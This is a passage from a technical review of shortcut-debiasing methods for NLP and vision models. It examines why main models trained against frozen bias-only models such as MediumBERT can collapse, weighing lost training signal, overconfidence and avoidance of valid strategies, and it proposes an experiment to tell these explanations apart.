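The main model could also fail because it has too little left to learn from, even if it doesn't avoid any valid strategy that the frozen model has learned. Sanh and colleagues explain their failed run with MediumBERT this way. A larger frozen model is more accurate and more confident, so it is confidently correct on more of the training examples, and these give the main model almost no gradient. It is also confidently wrong on fewer examples, and these give the largest gradients. On this account, the main model runs short of useful examples regardless of whether the frozen model solved the others with a shortcut, a valid strategy or memory.

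Clark and colleagues had already raised this possibility in 2019. On examples where the frozen model does well, the ensemble's prediction is mostly right from the start, which in their words "effectively reduces the amount of training data."

An extreme case separates the lost-signal explanation from the avoidance argument. Suppose a frozen model has memorised the label of every training example and can do nothing else. It has no valid strategy for the main model to avoid, but it gives every correct label a probability close to 100%, so the main model receives almost no gradient from any example.

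### A label written in front of the hypothesis

Sanh and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating this effect. They took 20,000 MNLI training examples and put a digit in front of each hypothesis: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The digit matched the correct label with a probability they chose and otherwise stood for a wrong label. They trained TinyBERT on these examples, froze it, trained BERT against it and tested both models on MNLI pairs with uninformative digits.

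Once the digit was right in at least 60% of the training examples, BERT's accuracy fell more slowly with the product of experts than with ordinary training. Accuracy with the product of experts also fell as the digit became almost always right. Sanh and colleagues call this a "few-shot regime", because following the digit then gives a wrong answer on very few examples.

The table below gives a rough calculation, not a measurement, of how fast the signal shrinks. It assumes that the frozen model has learned only how reliable the digit is, and that the main model is still undecided among the three labels. The gradients are for the correct label's logit, summed over the training set. The last column estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted examples, using the standard formula of the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

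| Digit right | Examples with a wrong digit | Gradient from right digits | Gradient from wrong digits | Total, compared with ordinary training | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8,000 | 4,800 | 6,400 | 84% | 17,800 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 28% | 6,900 |
| 99% | 200 | 198 | 199 | 3% | 790 |

Sanh and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that can compensate for the fall in the total gradient. It scales each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so gradients that are small everywhere can still produce normal updates. The uneven distribution across examples is harder to fix. When the digit is right 99% of the time, 200 examples supply half of the gradient, and the main model has to learn natural language inference largely from them.

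TinyBERT's test accuracy dropped to 0% when the digit was right in 90% of the training examples. A model that followed random digits would still be right a third of the time, so the test digits may always have stood for a wrong label. If so, a reversed shortcut would have raised the main model's score by ruling out a wrong answer. When the digit was right in nearly 100% of the training examples, the main model's accuracy must then have dropped either because it had too few useful examples or because it still followed the digit.

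### The value of the easy examples

Discounting these examples does harm only if the main model could have learned something from them besides the shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar looked for evidence of this on MNLI and FEVER. They compared an ordinary BERT with two kinds of bias-only model, one that received only the hypothesis or claim, and TinyBERT. They restricted the comparison to *easy* examples, meaning those that both models get right. To find out which words mattered to a model, they removed one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and recorded how far the correct label's logit fell:

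effect of token j = m(y) with the full input − m(y) without token j

This produces one list of effects per model for each example. Amirkhani and Pilehvar measured how similar the two lists were, and used 1,000 examples they had judged by hand to set the cut-off for counting the lists as different.

On MNLI, BERT and the hypothesis-only model were both right on 5,381 of the 9,815 validation pairs, but they relied on clearly different words in 1,723 of these (32%). With TinyBERT in place of the hypothesis-only model, the share was also 32% (1,973 of 6,090). On FEVER, it was about a third with the claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. In one MNLI pair labelled contradiction, the bias-only model relied mostly on the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis.

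Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore conclude that reducing the influence of every example a bias-only model can solve wastes training data. On MNLI, the examples in question are 18% to 20% of the validation set, because the 32% is a share of the easy examples only. The waste would also be uneven across labels. With the hypothesis-only model on MNLI, and with both bias-only models on FEVER, BERT's cues differed from the bias-only model's most often where the premise or evidence supports the second sentence. Where it contradicts the second sentence, BERT mostly used the same cues as the bias-only model.

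The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. A main model that relies on different words might be using a different shortcut, as Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge. Their manual check doesn't settle whether removing words shows how a model decides, because the annotators judged the same lists of word-removal effects that the similarity score compares. On the other hand, the comparison with the hypothesis-only model includes only words in the hypothesis. It leaves out whatever BERT took from the premise, so it may understate the difference between the two models.

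In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained BERT on MNLI against a frozen word-overlap model and found that the main model's loss of in-distribution accuracy came largely from examples the frozen model could solve. When they recombined the two models at test time, accuracy on MNLI returned to the level of ordinary training, but the score on HANS was again as poor as under ordinary training.

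The loss was larger on the Quora question pairs, where almost 80% of the training examples can be classified correctly from word overlap alone. On 53% of the training examples, the frozen model gave the correct label a probability above 80%. On MNLI, it gave any label a probability that high on only 12% of examples. Training against the frozen model lowered BERT's accuracy on the matched MNLI test set by 1.6 points. On Quora, accuracy on true duplicates fell from 88.4% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the other pairs rose by a point.

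Lost training signal would produce this pattern, with more damage on datasets where the frozen model solves more examples. Giving up the overlap shortcut would also produce it, because that shortcut helps more on Quora than on MNLI.

### Too few examples would leave the model guessing

A main model that received no usable signal would keep guessing and score about 33% on MNLI. The model trained against MediumBERT scored 28% and rejected entailment for 97% of the HANS pairs, so it had learned to answer that way during training.

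Too little data is also an unlikely explanation. BERT needs very little of MNLI to do better than guessing. Nine of the ten small-sample models of Utama and colleagues scored between 61% and 65% after training on only 2,000 random examples. MediumBERT would have to be right on more than 99.5% of the 393,000 training examples to leave fewer than 2,000 mistakes. Sanh and colleagues don't report MediumBERT's accuracy on the training set, but it was right on only about 80% of new examples, so it's unlikely to have reached 99.5% after three passes through the data.

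The best reply is that the remaining examples are the ones the frozen model gets wrong, not a random sample. They probably include many disputed or mislabelled pairs, and they contradict whatever patterns the frozen model has learned. Another experiment in *Mind the Trade-off* suggests how much influence such examples can have. Utama and colleagues added up to 2,500 pairs from PAWS, most of which share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, to roughly 362,000 Quora training pairs. Ordinary BERT became better at recognising the non-duplicates in PAWS and slowly worse at recognising the duplicates. With the product of experts, both changes were much larger. Accuracy reached 93% on the non-duplicates but fell sharply on the duplicates, although the added pairs made up less than 1% of the training data.

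This reply can account for a reversed shortcut, but it changes the explanation for the main model's failure from too little remaining signal to a signal that points the wrong way. The signal's direction depends on the frozen model's confidence. In the earlier example, where 80 of the 100 pairs were entailed, the exceptions outweighed the rest only when the frozen model gave entailment a probability above 80%.

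### When the frozen model is overconfident

A model is overconfident when the probabilities it gives its predictions are higher than the share of them that are correct. Xiong and colleagues prove two theorems about how an overconfident bias-only model affects the main model. Both concern tasks with two equally common labels, here A and B, and a main model that has reached the optimum of the product of experts.

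An ordinary classifier answers A when the true probability of A is above 50%. The main model at the optimum compares P(A)/b(A) with P(B)/b(B). Since the two probabilities in each pair sum to 1, this comparison simplifies, and the main model answers A exactly when

P(A | x) > b(A | x)

The threshold is now the frozen model's probability instead of 50%. This restates the two-label theorem from the previous section.

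The other theorem concerns the main model's agreement with the valid predictor, P(y | r). Xiong and colleagues group together all inputs for which the frozen model gives A the same probability, l, and call this group S(l). The *calibration error* on the group is the difference between that probability and the actual share of A:

|l − P(A | S(l))|

According to the theorem, once this error exceeds a threshold δ, the main model agrees with the valid predictor on a smaller share of the group as the error grows. The proof assumes that the shortcut and the remaining features are conditionally independent given the label, and that the shortcut's true predictive value varies only within a limited range inside the group.

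Under these assumptions, the true odds of A are the odds from the shortcut multiplied by the odds from the valid features. For example, a shortcut that makes A 80% likely gives odds of 4 to 1.

- If the frozen model gives A 80%, the main model answers A when the true odds exceed 4, which happens exactly when the valid features make A more likely than B. This is the correct rule.
- If the frozen model gives A 95%, the true odds have to exceed 19. The valid odds must then exceed 19/4, or 4.75, which is a probability of 83%. Whenever the valid features put A between 50% and 83%, the main model wrongly answers B.
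- If the frozen model gives A 60%, the valid features need to put A only above 27%. The main model still follows the shortcut to some extent.

The threshold δ depends on how decisive the valid features are. If they always give one of the labels a probability of at least 90%, no input falls between 50% and 83%, so a frozen probability of 95% does no harm. In this example, the main model would start wrongly rejecting A only when the frozen model gave A more than 97%. Overconfidence should therefore do more damage on tasks such as natural language inference, where even good evidence leaves doubt.

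### Measuring and correcting the error

Xiong and colleagues then measured the calibration of four frozen models on the training data. They sorted predictions into bins by probability, took the gap between the average probability and the actual frequency of a label in each bin, and averaged these gaps over bins and labels. A score of 0 means perfect calibration.

They also corrected the frozen model's probabilities before training the main model. They tried two methods. *Temperature scaling* divides the frozen model's logits by a single number T before the softmax, which leaves the most likely label the same. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% become 59%, 21% and 21%. *Dirichlet calibration* multiplies the list of log probabilities by a learned matrix, so it can treat each label differently and can change which one is most likely.

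| Frozen model | Error before correction | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap features, MNLI | 9.83 | 7.70 | 4.47 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples, MNLI | 7.41 | 3.07 | 1.45 |
| Claim only, FEVER | 7.11 | 6.23 | 1.73 |
| Hypothesis only, MNLI | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.87 |

The word-overlap model and the small-sample BERT were overconfident. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, so an inaccurate frozen model isn't always an overconfident one.

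The next table gives the percentage accuracy of main models trained with the product of experts. The scores on the balanced FEVER test are for the first of its two versions.

| Frozen model | Test | Ordinary training | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | MNLI | 84.2 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Word overlap | HANS | 61.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
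| Small-sample BERT | MNLI | 84.2 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| Small-sample BERT | HANS | 61.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 70.7 |
| Claim only | FEVER | 87.1 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Claim only | Balanced FEVER | 56.5 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI Hard | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

Correcting the two overconfident models recovered 1.1 to 1.6 points on MNLI, several times the variation between runs. Correcting the underconfident model made it more confident, which lowered MNLI accuracy slightly, as the theory predicts. The gains on HANS were 0.9 to 2.6 points, but none is convincing on its own because the standard deviations there range from 1.0 to 3.4 points. On FEVER, Dirichlet calibration brought a clearer gain of 3.9 points on the balanced test.

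Not all of this comes from better calibration. Dirichlet calibration also raised the word-overlap model's own accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so the main model was in effect trained against a different bias-only model. One possible reason is the mismatch described earlier, in which a frozen model built from overlap features gives entailment half of the probability by default, although entailment makes up only a third of MNLI. Dirichlet calibration uses a matrix, which can correct this mismatch in a way that a single temperature can't. The small-sample BERT is a cleaner test because its accuracy barely changed (63.2% to 63.4%). But Xiong and colleagues had no separate data there for choosing when to stop, and they used the calibrated models from the second-to-last pass through the data, which may have helped a little.

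Temperature scaling doesn't change the frozen model's answers, so it isolates confidence better. Xiong and colleagues varied the temperature T by hand from 0.7 to 1.5 and found that the main model's accuracy on MNLI rose as the frozen model became less confident. They take this to confirm their theorem. But accuracy would also rise if lost signal were the problem, because a less confident frozen model leaves more gradient on the examples it answers correctly. At very high temperatures, the frozen model has no influence and the main model trains as it would without it.

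A remedy for lost signal that Utama and colleagues proposed alongside their small-sample models also shows how the two explanations overlap. During training, they raise the frozen model's probabilities to a power that falls gradually from 1 to 0.8, then renormalise them. This is equivalent to temperature scaling with T rising from 1 to 1.25. It raised accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9%, much as Xiong and colleagues' correction did for the same kind of frozen model. On HANS, it lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8%, whereas the correction raised it by 0.9 points. If the difference on HANS is real, it favours matching the frozen model's confidence to its accuracy over simply lowering that confidence, but both changes are within the usual variation between runs.

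Utama and colleagues wanted an overconfident frozen model. One pass over 5,000 examples gave them a model hardly more confident than a uniform guess. They preferred three passes over 2,000 examples because a confident model separates the shortcut examples more sharply from the rest. The corrected models' results count against this preference, at least for the product of experts. A frozen model can rank examples well by how much the shortcut explains them and still give probabilities too extreme to divide out.

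### Where calibration made little difference

For learned-mixin, calibrating the word-overlap model lowered HANS accuracy from 65.5% to 63.2% with temperature scaling and to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration. The theorems don't cover learned-mixin. Its learned weight multiplies the frozen model's log probabilities, so the weight can cancel any temperature by growing or shrinking in proportion. Temperature scaling should therefore have little effect beyond changing where training starts, and the drop is again within the variation between runs.

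Correction also had no consistent effect on images. Xiong and colleagues trained a classifier to sort ImageNet photographs into nine groups, using a frozen model that used only small patches of each image and so probably relied on texture. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard image classifiers tend to misclassify, the product of experts scored 31.8% without correction, 31.9% with temperature scaling and 30.5% with Dirichlet calibration. These results fit their theorem, since the content of a photograph usually leaves little doubt about its group. They also make overconfidence a less likely cause of the poor results that Clark and colleagues reported in 2020 for digits and animal photographs.

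None of these experiments reproduces a collapse. In the language experiments, no frozen model classified more than 70% of its training data correctly, with or without correction, and every main model stayed within 6 points of ordinary training on in-distribution data. Explaining the 28% on MNLI by overconfidence means extending the theory to a much stronger frozen model than any Xiong and colleagues tested.

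### Accurate on average, overconfident on some examples

The synthetic test with two added tokens, described earlier, is the best direct evidence that misplaced confidence produces a reversed shortcut. On the examples where only the main model could detect that the first token was unreliable, it gave that token's label 22.5% instead of the unbiased 33%.

A calibration score would not have revealed the problem, because the frozen model gives the first token's label a probability of 79%, which is exactly right on average. The model is overconfident where the token is random and underconfident where the token is right 90% of the time. At the optimum, and with no other evidence, the main model would give the token's label 55% on the reliable examples. It would therefore still follow the shortcut on those examples, and on the others it would treat the token as evidence against its label.

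The results agree with this calculation. On test data where the tokens behaved as in training, bias product scored 84.98%, compared with 78.86% for a model trained with random tokens, so the main model was still benefiting from the shortcut on the reliable examples.

Neither of Xiong and colleagues' corrections would help here, because they adjust the frozen model's output without using the input, and that output is the same whether or not the token is reliable. The theorem on agreement with the valid predictor doesn't apply either, because the last token breaks conditional independence. The same problem may arise without planted tokens when the frozen model is strong and the task is real, since a better main model can often detect the kinds of sentence pair on which the frozen model is unreliable.

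### Predictions on the frozen model's own training data

The theory also requires the frozen probabilities to be P(y | s), the probability of each label given the shortcut features, and to be as accurate for new examples as for old ones. But a model may memorize the labels of examples it was trained on. Cross-entropy loss falls as the probability of each correct label moves towards 100%, even when the features justify only 70%. This can make the model more confident on its training examples than it should be on new examples of the same kind.

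Measuring calibration on the training data can hide this overconfidence. If the model has memorised the labels, it is very confident and nearly always right, so it appears well calibrated. A temperature fitted to those predictions would leave them extreme or make them more extreme. A proper check needs examples the model has not trained on.

Clark and colleagues warned in 2019 that the frozen model should not overfit the training set it shares with the classifier, but they considered this a minor risk for models as simple as theirs. A linear classifier with five inputs can't memorise hundreds of thousands of labels. But MediumBERT has 41 million parameters, and Sanh and colleagues used its predictions on the same examples they had trained it on. The small-sample method avoids most of this problem by using predictions only on unseen examples, though its frozen model was still overconfident.

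Memorisation would also reduce the training signal. If the frozen model has memorised the exceptions to a shortcut, it no longer gets them wrong, so the main model loses the examples that would have trained it not to use the shortcut. Memorisation could then cause both the lost signal and the overconfidence, and fitting the frozen model on one part of the data and predicting on another would reduce both.

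### Calibration cannot separate valid features from shortcuts

Even perfect calibration leaves one problem untouched. Suppose the frozen model reads the shortcut features, s, and also some valid ones, v, leaving only the remainder, u, to the main model. If its probabilities are exactly right, they equal P(y | s, v). Bayes' rule gives

P(y | s, v, u) ∝ P(y | s, v) × P(u | y, s, v)

Dividing out the frozen model's probabilities leaves the main model with

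p(y | x) ∝ P(u | y, s, v)

This is only the evidence that u adds once s and v are known. Everything the frozen model could learn from v is lost, even though v is valid, and correcting the frozen model's confidence would not restore it. If u adds nothing, the main model gives every label the same probability and scores at chance.

The main model can therefore fall to chance accuracy even when the frozen model isn't overconfident, and Clark and colleagues reported only a fall to chance in 2020. A score reliably below chance, as with MediumBERT, requires the frozen model's probabilities to be too high on at least some kinds of example. The frozen model could be overconfident throughout, or it could be overconfident on some kinds of example and underconfident on others, so that its errors cancel out on average. Calibrating MediumBERT might have stopped the main model from answering against good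 evidence, but the main model could still have learned only what MediumBERT had missed.

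## Evidence that could decide between the explanations

The explanations differ on how far the main model's accuracy can fall, whether its inner layers still contain valid features, and which property of the frozen model makes the failure worse.

| Explanation | Main model's accuracy | Valid features in its inner layers | Failure gets worse with |
|---|---|---|---|
| It avoids valid strategies that the frozen model learned | Down to chance, if the frozen probabilities are accurate | Missing, or present but unused | The frozen model's accuracy where shortcuts fail |
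| It receives too little training signal | Down to chance | Hardly better than before training | The share of training examples the frozen model gets confidently right |
| The frozen model is overconfident | Possibly below chance | Present, but used to answer wrongly | The gap between the frozen model's confidence and its accuracy on new examples |

In this table, the frozen model's size matters only through its accuracy and confidence. This fits the mild effect of freezing Utama and colleagues' BERT, which was full-size but trained on a small sample. In Sanh and colleagues' sweep, accuracy rose with size, and confidence probably did too, so we can't tell from the sweep which of the three caused the failure.

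### Higher accuracy on misleading photographs

Clark and colleagues' 2020 experiments on animal photographs provide an example of a milder failure, with full scores. To find photographs with misleading backgrounds, they trained a classifier to identify the animal group from each small patch of an image separately, then selected the test images where it misclassified most patches. The background often caused these mistakes, because the classifier associated leaves with insects, water with fish and open sky with birds.

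They averaged the frozen model's predictions over all patches of an image and trained ResNet-18 against this model, using learned-mixin with the entropy penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Under 5% of patches right | Under 10% right | Under 20% right | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.42 | 80.53 | 83.22 | 90.70 |
| Against the frozen patch model | 87.71 | 87.54 | 86.93 | 78.38 |

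The whole test set includes the misleading images, so the second model must score below 78.38% on the rest. A model that ignored the patch evidence should do about equally well on both kinds of image. The second model does at least 9 points better on images where the patches mislead, and its accuracy falls slightly as the patches become more reliable. A reversed shortcut would produce this pattern, for example if the model treated water as evidence against fish. Losing valid strategies would explain the drop on the whole test set, but not the 9-point gain over ordinary training on the most misleading images.

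Clark and colleagues selected the misleading images using the same patch predictions that make up the frozen model, which complicates both readings. Where fewer than 5% of the patches are right, the group that most patches favour is always wrong, so a model can gain accuracy just by ruling it out. With six groups, this would raise random guessing only from 17% to 20%, but it would help much more when the main model is undecided between the right group and the one the patches favour. The 87.71% is therefore too high an estimate of how well the model recognises animals without help from the background. Clark and colleagues also chose the strength of the entropy penalty on images selected in the same way, which favours settings that reverse the shortcut.

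Selecting images by the patch classifier's errors differs from selecting them by background, because a small patch can show fur, feathers or scales, which are valid evidence. The selected images may also contain a different mix of animals. For instance, if the patch classifier rarely answers "snake", many snakes will end up among the misleading images, and a main model that answers "snake" too often will do well on them. A reversed shortcut is still the most likely explanation, though the result is far from a collapse. Showing the same animals against a plain background would test for a reversed shortcut more directly.

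### Tests on which a reversed shortcut raises the score

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues measured how much a model can gain from a similar weakness in VQA-CP. They built a program that ignores the image and reads only the question type. It picks answers at random, with each answer's probability inversely proportional to its frequency in training for that type. In another test, they took an ordinary trained model and discarded its top answer to every question.

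The table lists these alongside the 2019 results for learned-mixin. All figures are percentages. The last column shows accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set.

| Method | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions | Whole VQA-CP test | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Learned-mixin | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 | 48.78 | – |
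| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 52.01 | – |
| Inverted random answers | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| Ordinary training, top answer discarded | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |

The inverted random answers beat both versions of learned-mixin on yes/no and number questions. Rejecting the usual answer to a yes/no question leaves only one alternative, so a model can get it right just by reversing the shortcut. On the other questions, rejecting the usual answer still leaves hundreds of possible answers.

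Plain learned-mixin improved by about 30 points on yes/no questions but only 2 on each of the other kinds, so much of its success on VQA-CP could come from a reversed shortcut. The gains of 1.6 and 3.0 points on other questions are harder to get by reversing a shortcut, but they are small enough that differences between implementations could matter.

The usual check on in-distribution accuracy does not detect this problem. Most researchers retrain their method on VQA v2 and report the new model's score there, but that dataset's answers are more balanced, so the retrained model has less of a shortcut to reverse. Teney and colleagues recommend testing a single trained model on both the VQA-CP test set and held-out training questions. The frozen-model run of 2020, described earlier, passes the check they recommend.

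Teney and colleagues also varied the strength of their own debiasing method, which penalises the model for giving the right answer when the question is paired with a random image. At the setting with the best overall test score, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.4% on the VQA-CP test but fell from 64.7% to 54.2% on the held-out questions. When they trained and tested on the other questions alone, test accuracy peaked at 48.0% at a much weaker setting, then declined as the strength increased. Stronger debiasing can therefore keep raising the overall test score after it has stopped improving answers to these harder questions.

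### Probing for shortcuts

Accuracy alone can't show whether a valid feature is missing or misused. That requires looking at the *representation*, the list of numbers that the inner layers pass to the final layer. Researchers often do this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the representation while the network is kept fixed.

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov probed debiased BERT models for known shortcuts. One probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and another predicted whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. They used *compression* to measure how easy each property was to extract. Compression is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without any help, divided by the number needed with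 the help of the representation. A compression of 1 means the representation does not help, and higher values mean the property is easier to extract.

The table gives their results on MNLI, with percent accuracy on the non-entailed half of the matching HANS group. Reweighting here means the method that raises (1 − b) to a power.

| BERT model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
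|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, frozen TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Reweighting, frozen TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |

Models whose answers relied less on overlap had representations from which overlap was easier to extract. Strengthening the debiasing by raising the power in the reweighting method also increased compression. The increase for the product of experts was modest, at one to two standard deviations.

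Across models, the link between success on the out-of-distribution test and compression is less certain. Mendelson and Belinkov report seven correlations, one for each combination of dataset and shortcut. Six are positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negation in MNLI is −0.26. Each covers only six to eight models, and with so few, none is statistically significant at the 5% level.

These results rule out the idea that training against a frozen model works by deleting the shortcut from the network. A reversed shortcut would require word overlap to be easier to extract, because a model has to detect overlap to answer against it. But a model might also detect overlap to treat high-overlap pairs more carefully, and a probe doesn't show how the network uses the information.

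Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for nine general sentence properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. On average, the debiased models did about as well as ordinary BERT or slightly better, so debiasing had not caused a general loss of linguistic information. But none of the nine properties is a strategy for natural language inference, and the probed models had all learned their task.

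A footnote in the same paper reports that some methods did not converge, notably the product of experts and reweighting when the frozen model was trained on a small sample, although Utama and colleagues had successfully trained a product of experts with a small-sample model. Mendelson and Belinkov suspect that the result depends heavily on the choice of weak model, but they give no scores or probe results for the failed runs.

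### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only the network's final layer tests more directly whether valid features survive. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way on data with a shortcut, then freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. If accuracy recovers where the shortcut fails, the valid features were already in the representation and the old last layer wasn't using them well.

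They report *worst-group accuracy*, which is accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the network handles worst. In one experiment, the network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matched the bird in 95% of the training photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. When the background matched in every training photograph, the same change raised it from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the shortcut had barely interfered with learning to recognise the birds.

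These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have had useful bird features from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify. When the shortcut was always right in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer made it high when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the shortcut was right in 99% or 95% of cases, networks with a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three versions.

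Applying the same procedure to a collapsed main model would separate some of the explanations. If an overconfident frozen model caused the main model to use valid features in the wrong direction, a new last layer should restore much of the main model's accuracy. If the main model received too little signal, a new last layer should do little better on it than on BERT before any MNLI training. The comparison with BERT is essential because pretrained BERT already contains a good deal of linguistic information. The avoidance view fits either result, since the main model may never have learned the valid strategy or may have learned it without using it.

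A recovery would need a further check. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that the method can improve worst-group accuracy but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to shortcuts. For a model trained on MNLI, the check would be to test the new last layer on each half of HANS separately.

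### Searching for an unbiased subnetwork

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, used a stricter test. They left a trained network's weights unchanged and learned only which neurons or filters to switch off, looking for a smaller network inside it that relies less on the shortcut. One of their datasets shows handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images whose colours are unrelated to the digits, for different shares of training images whose colour matches the digit. It includes the figures they list for learned-mixin.

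| Training images with matching colour | Ordinary network | Best subnetwork | Learned-mixin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.9 | 96.1 | 88.3 |
| 99.5% | 75.1 | 92.2 | 78.2 |
| 99.7% | 66.1 | 90.8 | 50.2 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 15.7 | – |

Up to 99.7%, the ordinary network contained a subnetwork that was much more accurate than the full network. At 99.9%, the search found almost no improvement. An older search method that uses training images without the colour shortcut reached only 19.9% accuracy, and De Moura Matos and colleagues conclude that a good unbiased subnetwork "may not exist" in this case. The ordinary network's 10.0% accuracy matches both random guessing and always following the colour.

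This result suggests that a network can fail to develop a usable valid strategy when exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough. But it doesn't show that the valid features are missing, because switching neurons off is more restrictive than training a new last layer, which can also change the weight given to each feature. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on networks whose worst-group accuracy was 0% and could still recover the digit.

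De Moura Matos and colleagues then continued training the 15.7% subnetwork on the same images, giving each exception about 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary example. Accuracy rose to 60.5%, so the subnetwork could learn much of the task from the rare exceptions once they were weighted more heavily. Training against an accurate frozen model also gives exceptions most of the influence. The result is therefore some evidence that lost signal does not fully explain near-chance accuracy, at least on a task as simple as recognising digits.

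The learned-mixin results suggest the opposite. Learned-mixin was about as accurate as ordinary training when 1% of the images were exceptions, but 16 points worse when only 0.3% were. A shortage of useful examples or an overconfident bias-only model could have caused this decline. The results also include no measure of variation between runs.

De Moura Matos et al. and Kirichenko et al. studied networks trained in the ordinary way, and the debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov probed had not collapsed. Neither Clark et al. nor Sanh et al. describe testing what remained in the main model's inner layers in the two reported cases of near-chance accuracy.

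### A proposed experiment

The experiment proposed here would train BERT on MNLI against frozen bias-only models that differ in size, calibration and whether they predict on their own training data.

1. **Size and accuracy.** Train TinyBERT, MediumBERT and full-size BERT on all of MNLI, and another full-size BERT on about 2,000 examples. The last is larger than MediumBERT but much less accurate, which separates the two properties.
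2. **Held-out predictions.** For each model trained on all of MNLI, use its predictions on its own training examples in one condition. In the other, split the data into five parts, train on four and predict on the fifth, and repeat until every example has a held-out prediction. The small-sample model needs only the held-out condition, because it has seen almost none of the data.
3. **Calibration.** Use each set of predictions as it is, and again after temperature scaling fitted to examples that the frozen model did not train on.

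This gives 14 combinations, or 70 main models if each combination is trained with five random seeds. Each model would be tested on MNLI, with a separate score for each label, and on both halves of HANS.

Another training condition would isolate the effect of lost signal. It shuffles the frozen model's calibrated, held-out predictions among training examples that have the same correct label. This preserves the numbers of confidently right and confidently wrong predictions and the sizes of the gradients at the start of training, but the predictions are now related to the sentences only through the label. Conditional independence then holds by construction, and because MNLI's labels are balanced, the main model's optimum is an ordinary classifier. The main model has no strategy to avoid, so if it still fails, the cause must be the loss of signal.

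The table applies to any frozen model whose original predictions make the main model collapse.

| Main model with shuffled predictions | Main model with calibrated, held-out predictions | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Too little training signal |
| Learns normally | Learns normally | Overconfidence, including overconfidence from memorised labels |
| Learns normally | Stays near chance | Avoidance of what the frozen model learned |

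The results might well be mixed. For example, calibration could raise MNLI accuracy from 28% to about chance (33%), which would suggest that overconfidence caused the wrong answers and avoidance caused the remaining loss. If accuracy stayed below chance, the frozen model might still be overconfident on particular kinds of sentence pair, since a single temperature corrects only its average confidence.

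Finally, each collapsed main model would get a new last layer, trained on a few thousand unused sentence pairs in which neither negation nor word overlap predicts the label. An ordinarily trained BERT and a BERT without any MNLI training would go through the same procedure, as upper and lower reference points. If a collapsed model scored close to the ordinarily trained BERT, that would mean it had kept the valid features and misused them. A score close to that of the BERT without MNLI training would mean it had either never learned those features from MNLI or lost them during training. Saving the model at several points during training would help to distinguish these two cases.

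## Ways to spare valid strategies, and how well they work

Each remedy researchers have tried changes some of the conditions blamed for the loss of valid strategies, so its results also indirectly test those explanations. Training both models together makes it possible for the main model, rather than the bias-only model, to learn the valid strategies. Reducing the bias-only model's influence leaves more training signal on easy examples and limits the harm from overconfidence. Restricting what the bias-only model can learn is meant to keep it from learning valid strategies.

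### Training both models together

Clark and colleagues call their 2020 method *mixed capacity ensembling*. They train a small model and a large model at the same time, both on the full input, and use the large one at test time. The ensemble multiplies the two models' outputs and the class prior, and the loss is

loss = cross-entropy of the ensemble + w × cross-entropy of the small model alone

Without the second term, the loss would depend only on the product of the two outputs, and nothing would determine which model learned which pattern. The second term rewards the small model for predicting the label by itself, so the small model tends to learn the simple patterns. Clark and colleagues set w to 0.2 in all their main experiments.

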